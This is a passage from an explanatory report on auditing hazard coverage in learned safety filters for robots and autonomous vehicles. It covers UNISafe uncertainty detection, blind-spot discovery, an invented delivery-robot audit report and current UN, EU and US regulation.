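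UNISafe detects such predictions by comparing several small networks, known as an ensemble. Each network starts from different random settings and learns from the same recordings to predict the next state, in the compressed form that the learned simulator uses. In familiar situations they tend to give similar answers. Where they have no data, they have no reason to agree. Each network also estimates how much random variation to expect, so its prediction is a spread of outcomes. The filter measures disagreement as:

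u = H(all the predictions combined) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that the networks already predict, such as randomness in how a ball bounces.

For example, two networks predict where a delivery robot's front wheel will be in a moment, and their mean predictions are 40 centimetres apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the version of entropy that UNISafe uses gives u = 0.68. If each has a standard deviation of 40 centimetres, u is only 0.12, because a gap of that size is unremarkable when the outcome is so random. If the two predictions are identical, u is 0.

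The next step is to decide how much disagreement is too much. UNISafe sets the threshold, ε, with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-back data to control how often a rule gives a wrong answer. Suppose the developer holds back 99 familiar runs and wants few false alarms:

1. For each run, find the level of disagreement that only 5% of its steps exceed.
2. Sort the 99 levels from lowest to highest.
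3. Use the 95th as ε.

If new familiar runs resemble the held-back ones, at least 95% of them will have alarms on no more than 5% of their steps. This guarantee limits only false alarms in familiar situations and doesn't ensure that the filter will detect any unfamiliar ones.

Finally, UNISafe enlarges the failure set. It replaces the margin l in the reachability critic's equation with:

new margin = min{ l, κ · (ε − u) }

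κ is a positive number that sets the scale. The new margin is negative if the robot has failed in a known way or if the networks' disagreement, u, exceeds ε. If the robot is at the open hatch with 3 metres of clearance from the nearest person, and κ = 1, ε = 0.5 and u = 0.68, the new margin is min{3, −0.18} = −0.18, so the hatch counts as a failure although nobody listed it. Because the critic predicts future failures, the filter can turn the robot away before it reaches the edge, and the safety policy learns to steer back to familiar situations.

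### What UNISafe gained and what it cost

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table shows the results over 1,000 random starting positions. The last row uses the same design with a simpler measure of disagreement that doesn't separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness.

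| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with the simpler measure | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 50.9% |

UNISafe had about 100 fewer failures per 1,000 runs than the ordinary filter, but it left about 70 more runs unfinished and intervened five times as often. The arm still completed slightly more runs safely, so the trade was worthwhile in this task, though a manager might disagree in a factory where each intervention slows the line. The simpler measure of disagreement prevented a few more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished, so the developer's choice of measure matters a great deal.

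The training data for this task already included toppled blocks, so the result is evidence about a known hazard that the robot can cause in ways the data covers poorly, not about a new kind of hazard.

A simpler experiment comes closer to testing a new kind of hazard. The researchers trained a filter for a simulated car on 1,000 safe runs that never entered the two edges of the map, and then defined those edges as the failure. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Calibration matters, though, because it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states when the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3. The test also favoured the method, since the unfamiliar places were exactly the dangerous ones, while most unfamiliar things on a real street are harmless.

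The researchers also used UNISafe with a real robot arm playing Jenga. Their 720 training runs included 90 failures. When they replayed 50 recorded runs that had ended in a collapse, fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

With this repair, whoever collected the training data largely decides what counts as a hazard, because anything outside the data is suspect. The person who sets the false-alarm rate decides how far outside the data something has to be before it is flagged.

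### Hazards that look familiar

UNISafe can't detect a hazard that appeared often in training and carried no penalty. Suppose the robot fell into open hatches in the simulator hundreds of times during training without a penalty. All the networks have learned to predict what happens next, so their predictions nearly match, and u might be 0.02. The new margin is min{3, 0.5 − 0.02} = 0.48, which is positive, so the filter lets the robot drive on. More training data of the same kind would bring the predictions even closer together.

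Inverse reward design has the same weakness. If Lavaland had contained lava in training and the robot had crossed it, the method would have treated the missing penalty as a sign that the designer didn't mind.

UNISafe can also miss a hazard that is absent from its data if the hazard resembles something in the data, such as a hole that looks like dark paving. The researchers assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while the robot works, and a real hatch missing from the simulator could break that assumption. They also warn that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation is familiar.

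Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) already described this problem in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a car learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, it can't tell a street with an ambulance from one without, so it confidently drives on when it should pull over. They note that ordinary anomaly detection isn't directly suited to such cases because they needn't be rare or look odd.

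Their solution is to have a person, or a system with better sensors, watch the machine outside the simulator, in the real setting, and report unacceptable actions. A situation is a blind spot if it looks the same to the machine as at least one real situation where its chosen action would be unacceptable. One report of an unacceptable action is therefore enough to mark a blind spot, but a situation may still be unsafe however many acceptable actions are reported. A classifier then predicts where else blind spots are likely, and the machine asks for help there.

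They tested this in two simple video games, with a program in place of the human observer. In one, a bird had to fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but couldn't tell them apart. The table shows the results with an observer that objected only to serious mistakes.

| How the bird learned when to ask | Reward | Share of steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| It never asked | −316 | 0% |
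| An expert demonstrated, then reviewed the bird's choices | −373 | 5% |
| The observer corrected the bird as it flew | −125 | 14% |
| It always asked | 13 | 100% |

Learning from corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. Learning from reviewed demonstrations did worse than never asking, because the expert flew low from the start and the bird got no feedback on the dangerous positions it would reach by itself. Developers collecting feedback should therefore let people watch the machine's own behaviour, with someone ready to take over.

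This approach can account for the hatch that the delivery robot's camera can't see, but it makes the robot ask for help far more often than necessary. If the hatch is open on 1 pass in 200 and every pass looks the same, the robot has to ask every time, and 199 of every 200 requests are unnecessary. It could ask less often if hatches appeared only outside shops and the camera could see the shopfronts. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots usually come with a visible clue like this.

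### Matching the repairs to the gaps

A developer can combine these fixes. For the hatch, the developer could generate streets with open hatches, have people label the falls, and keep a filter for unfamiliar situations. However, combining fixes can also add false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly block 5% of safe actions will together block almost 10% of them if their errors are independent.

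The table shows which kinds of missing hazard each method can address. The entries are based on how the methods work, because no study has tested them all on the same missing hazards.

| Repair | Absent | Uncosted | Unsampled | Unobservable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People label failures on images | Only if real recordings include it | Yes, if the labellers mark it | Only if somebody stages it | No |
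| People judge whole runs | No | Yes, if they notice it | No | No |
| A vision-language model scores images | No | Only if a question covers it | No | No |
| A learned simulator generates scenes | Yes, if somebody asks for it and the video shows the harm | No | Yes, if somebody asks for it | No |
| The filter treats unfamiliar situations as failures | Only if it looks or behaves unlike the training data | No, if it is familiar | Often | No |
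| An observer corrects the machine in real use | Yes, if it happens under observation | Yes, if the observer objects | Only if it happens under observation | Partly, by asking for help in every situation that looks the same |

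## Deciding whether the audit is good enough for release

After the repairs and retests, somebody has to decide how each remaining gap affects the release. The developer and the auditor should agree on the rules for that decision before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer with a launch date can usually find a reason to dismiss a particular gap.

### What the report contains

The report has to identify exactly what the auditor examined, including the versions of the simulator, cost code, policy and critic, as well as the filter's threshold and the operating domain. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an engineer's warning that a driving model may behave differently once a company has converted it to run on the car's computer. The auditor should therefore test the critic in the form that will run on the machine.

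The rest of the report needs:

- the simulator's hazard list beside the reference list, with a mark for each hazard
- who chose each item, including the items whose origin nobody knows
- the result of the indifference test for each serious hazard
- catches, misses and false alarms on held-out hazards, given as counts
- the estimated number of unlisted hazards, with its range
- anything the developer refused to show or the auditor had no time to test
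- who paid for the audit
- a decision on each gap, the person responsible for it, and the events that would reopen it

Refusals are easy to leave out of an audit, but they can change what the other entries mean. For example, "No absent hazards found" means little if the auditor was not allowed to see which objects the simulator contains.

### Findings that stop or limit a release

A gap should stop the release if it could kill or seriously injure somebody in the operating domain and nothing reliable prevents that harm. Missing evidence can also be enough to stop it, because the auditor can't tell whether such a gap exists if the developer won't show its cost code or let the auditor stage events.

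Narrowing the operating domain works when the developer can predict where or when the hazard will occur. A delivery robot can stay at the depot when the pavements are icy. But a shopkeeper may open a hatch at any time, so the robot would have to avoid every street that has a hatch.

A separate safeguard suits a hazard that could occur anywhere but that a simple device can detect without the critic. The safeguard must not depend on the same weak input, because a second neural network using the same high-mounted camera would also miss the hatch.

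Minor gaps, such as scuffed walls, needn't delay a release if somebody is responsible for fixing them by a set date.

### A one-page report for the delivery robot

In this invented report, the auditor has examined a robot that carries groceries along the pavements of one city district.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Software 4.2, with the critic and filter as installed on the robot |
| Operating domain | Pavements and crossings in one district, in daylight, at up to 1.5 metres per second |
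| Reference list | 39 hazards, from two teams that worked separately |
| Not examined | Behaviour when the battery fails |
| Paid for by | The city, from the developer's permit fee |
| Overall decision | No release until the developer has fixed the penalty for knocking people over and the auditor has tested battery failure. After that, 20 robots for three months, each with a person walking behind |

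| Hazard | Gap | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling into an open cellar hatch | Absent: the simulated pavement has no holes | When the auditor added drops to the test scenes, the critic caught 120 of 300 and raised 15 false alarms in 300 safe twins | Require a separate safeguard: a downward-facing distance sensor that stops the wheels whatever the critic predicts |
| Blocking a kerb ramp while waiting to cross | Uncosted: the simulator has ramps and wheelchair users but returns no cost | The robot waited on the ramp at 66 of 400 simulated crossings | Narrow the operating domain: use only crossings with mapped ramps, and never wait within 2 metres of one |
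| Knocking a person over | Underpriced: the robot loses 5 points and earns 1 point per metre | A 200-metre errand on which it knocks somebody over scores 195, and staying at the depot scores 0 | Stop the release: set a separate limit for this hazard, retrain and test again |

The sensor has to detect the hatch early enough for the robot to stop. If the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres to stop, and a delay of a tenth of a second adds 0.15 metres. The sensor must therefore detect the edge at least 0.71 metres ahead.

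It also needs more tests than the critic had. About 3,000 varied trials without a miss would suggest that a fleet meeting 2,000 open hatches a year would have no more than about 2 falls a year. Whether 2 falls are acceptable depends on how often someone is in the cellar below.

The restriction on kerb ramps depends on an accurate map, and roadworks can move a ramp overnight. The developer should therefore also add a penalty for blocking ramps to the next version of the simulator.

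A separate limit on how often the robot knocks people over would be a better fix than a higher penalty. Suppose the city accepts at most one such collision per 100,000 km, which is 500,000 errands. The limit would then be 0.000002 collisions per errand. If a collision ends an errand halfway, the equivalent penalty under the indifference test is about 100 million points, and a robot that starts training with that penalty may learn never to leave the depot. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, the developer would need about 1.5 million simulated errands without a collision. That result would apply only to simulated pedestrians, so the first real robots have a person walking behind them.

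### Who can reject the evidence

An auditor hired by the developer can usually only advise. Those who can refuse a release are the developer's own managers, a customer or insurer whose contract requires an audit, and any public body whose permission the machine needs, which in the example is the city's permit office. Many US states have their own laws for pavement robots, and some of those laws limit what a city can demand.

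Some authorities act only after a release, as California's DMV did when it barred Waymo from freeways. This still gives the developer a reason to produce good evidence, but it doesn't help the first people the machine endangers.

### The safety case and UL 4600

Formal rules for self-driving cars increasingly rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. For the hatch, part of it might read:

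- Claim: the robot stops before any open hatch in its operating domain.
- Argument: a sensor that works without the critic detects the edge at least 0.71 metres ahead and cuts power to the wheels.
- Evidence: 3,000 trials at hatches of different shapes, in sun and rain, without a miss.
- Assumption: staff clean the sensor every morning.

A reviewer can challenge any of these lines, for example by asking what happens when mud covers the sensor at noon. A missing claim is harder to notice. If the developer had taken its claims from the simulator's hazard list, the safety case wouldn't mention hatches, and all its evidence could still be correct.

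UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL. It requires a safety case that covers hazards from broken parts, the surroundings, other people's behaviour and misuse. The standard includes long lists of prompts, and for many of them the developer must explain any omission. The prompts help developers notice hazards they might have forgotten, but as with ISO 21448, an auditor still has to check that every hazard in the safety case also appears in the simulator.

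UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark or define how safe is safe enough. It requires independent assessment, but the assessor may work for the same company if they are sufficiently separate from the team that built the product.

After release, UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, measurements that test whether a claim in the safety case is still true. Suppose the delivery robot's safety case claims that it blocks a kerb ramp at no more than 1 in 10,000 crossings. If it blocks three in the first 5,000, the claim is probably false, since a robot that just met the limit would block three or more only about 1.4% of the time. The developer then has to find the cause and revise the case, even if nobody was hurt.

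### The UN and EU rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

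Both rely more on the safety case, monitoring in use and the manufacturer's safety management than on pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative explained this to the forum in March, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Manufacturers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The rules apply to road vehicles, so they wouldn't normally cover a pavement robot.

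A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must show that the simulation is credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes a framework for judging this. In separate talks on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle rules, officials have not yet agreed on levels of credibility or on the qualifications assessors need, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

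Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the introduction to the text on EUR-Lex, performance tests alone aren't enough because these systems are so complex. The manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. An annex covers the credibility of simulation used to validate the system, including what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, and whether it suits the claim the manufacturer wants to support.

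That last condition matters because a simulator that is credible for one purpose can be misleading when used for another. Only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed reported measures of more than one of the following: sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes.

### US federal practice

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mainly acts after release, through enforcement and defect investigations. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, described this system in its comments on the UN draft.

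NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards, such as those without a steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how the agency can now attach operating terms to an exemption and change them later. A manufacturer might start with a few slow vehicles in one area and then ask to expand. An auditor could narrow an operating domain in the same way. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing an exemption request for a driverless delivery vehicle made by Robomart.

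NHTSA also considered a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would have examined companies' safety evidence. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026 because it expected few companies to join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

There are no federal standards yet for how well automated vehicles drive. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked for comments on a way to define and assess their safety. The government promised the first such standards in its September 2026 strategy, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, aims to finish them before the president's current term ends, Transport Topics reports.

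The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). The draft that a House committee discussed in January 2026 would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases (Smart Cities Dive). The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, objected that the draft would allow vehicles onto the market without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

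### Disclosure of the training simulator's hazard list

As the official notices and summaries describe them, these rules concern evidence about the finished vehicle, and none specifically requires a developer to disclose what its training simulator penalised. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the UN draft, which covers how and where a manufacturer tests a vehicle to show that it is safe. The summary doesn't mention the simulator in which the vehicle learned to drive.

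A company may use one simulator for both purposes, but a credibility review would still assess how well it reproduces reality. A simulator could reproduce a cellar hatch perfectly and still not penalize the robot for falling in.

An authority that reviews a safety case can still ask how the developer found the hazards and whether the critic was trained on them. For now, anyone who needs the training list should require it in a contract or permit.

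### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, published in June 2025, describes twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether it is ready to release safety-relevant software, enter a new kind of area or introduce a new vehicle. They cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well where it will operate and deals with known risks, and whether Waymo can detect new risks after release. An internal steering committee and an internal safety board help make the decision and check the remaining risk against targets set in advance.

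Setting targets in advance is good practice, and using several criteria means that a strong average isn't enough to justify release. But the company sets these rules itself, and its own staff apply them. Waymo acknowledges in the same post that the industry has no agreed way to establish readiness.

The release that led to the school-bus recall came two months after the post. If Waymo applied its criteria to that release as described, the criteria didn't catch the fault. One failure doesn't show that the criteria are poor, since nobody outside the company knows how many faulty releases they have stopped. An auditor should ask Waymo for that number.

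### What practitioners in nine companies reported

Other companies have no settled answer either. For a July 2026 study, Song and colleagues interviewed nine people for about an hour each. The interviewees develop or test self-driving systems at nine different companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Four had two to four years of experience in the field, and five had seven to twelve.

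No participant reported an established method for telling when the tested scenarios are sufficient. Participants used coverage scores, mileage targets, requirements and certification tests. Two said they relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear. One participant built formal safety arguments but still found it hard to define "safe enough" for the whole system. Limited time and equipment sometimes restricted coverage or led teams to accept known limitations.

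The study had only nine participants. Seven came through the researchers' existing contacts, and none worked in the United States. The study therefore can't show how common these difficulties are or rule out that some company has a good method. But it gives an auditor a reason to ask for details when a developer says its scenario coverage is "complete".

Song and colleagues draw on the interviews to propose a process whose possible outcomes include release, a restricted operating domain, further testing and redesign. Nobody has yet tested the whole process in an industrial project.

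### Who should do the audit

Developers have good reasons to do much of the work themselves. Some hazards come from details that only they know. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, and a pedestrians' group could hardly have guessed that. An outsider may also take months to learn the code. And a rival who obtained the penalties and thresholds could copy the results of years of experiments.

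Heavy demands can also deter companies from joining voluntary schemes. Crowell & Moring report that carmakers told NHTSA the reporting burden of AV STEP would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. This is evidence about what companies will volunteer for. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, drew the opposite conclusion and asked for a mandatory programme.

The argument for involving outsiders is that developers can't easily list a danger they have never experienced, and have a financial reason not to look for long. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) relays reports from North American city transport departments that their emergency crews have been unable to move driverless cars quickly away from emergency scenes, a problem that a penalty for collisions wouldn't cover.

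In another example, a group called Sentient Futures asked the UN's experts in May 2026 to include animals in the definition of other road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts replied that the draft already described animal behaviour in detail, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects, but they agreed to consider the change. Both sides helped, because the outsiders pointed out an omission in the definition and the experts knew what the rest of the draft covered and where a broad definition could cause trouble.

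Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. An outside auditor doesn't remove this problem if the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a more agreeable one next time.

The two kinds of knowledge can be combined without publishing the code. Wheelchair users, shopkeepers and firefighters could write a reference list of hazards for the delivery robot before seeing the developer's list. The developer's engineers would then stage each event while an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement watched and read the cost code. The city would choose the auditor and publish the hazards, their marks and the decisions, but not the penalties or thresholds. A shopkeeper who read the entry "may fall into an open cellar hatch" would know to put a barrier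 round the hatch, while a rival would learn little about the critic from it.
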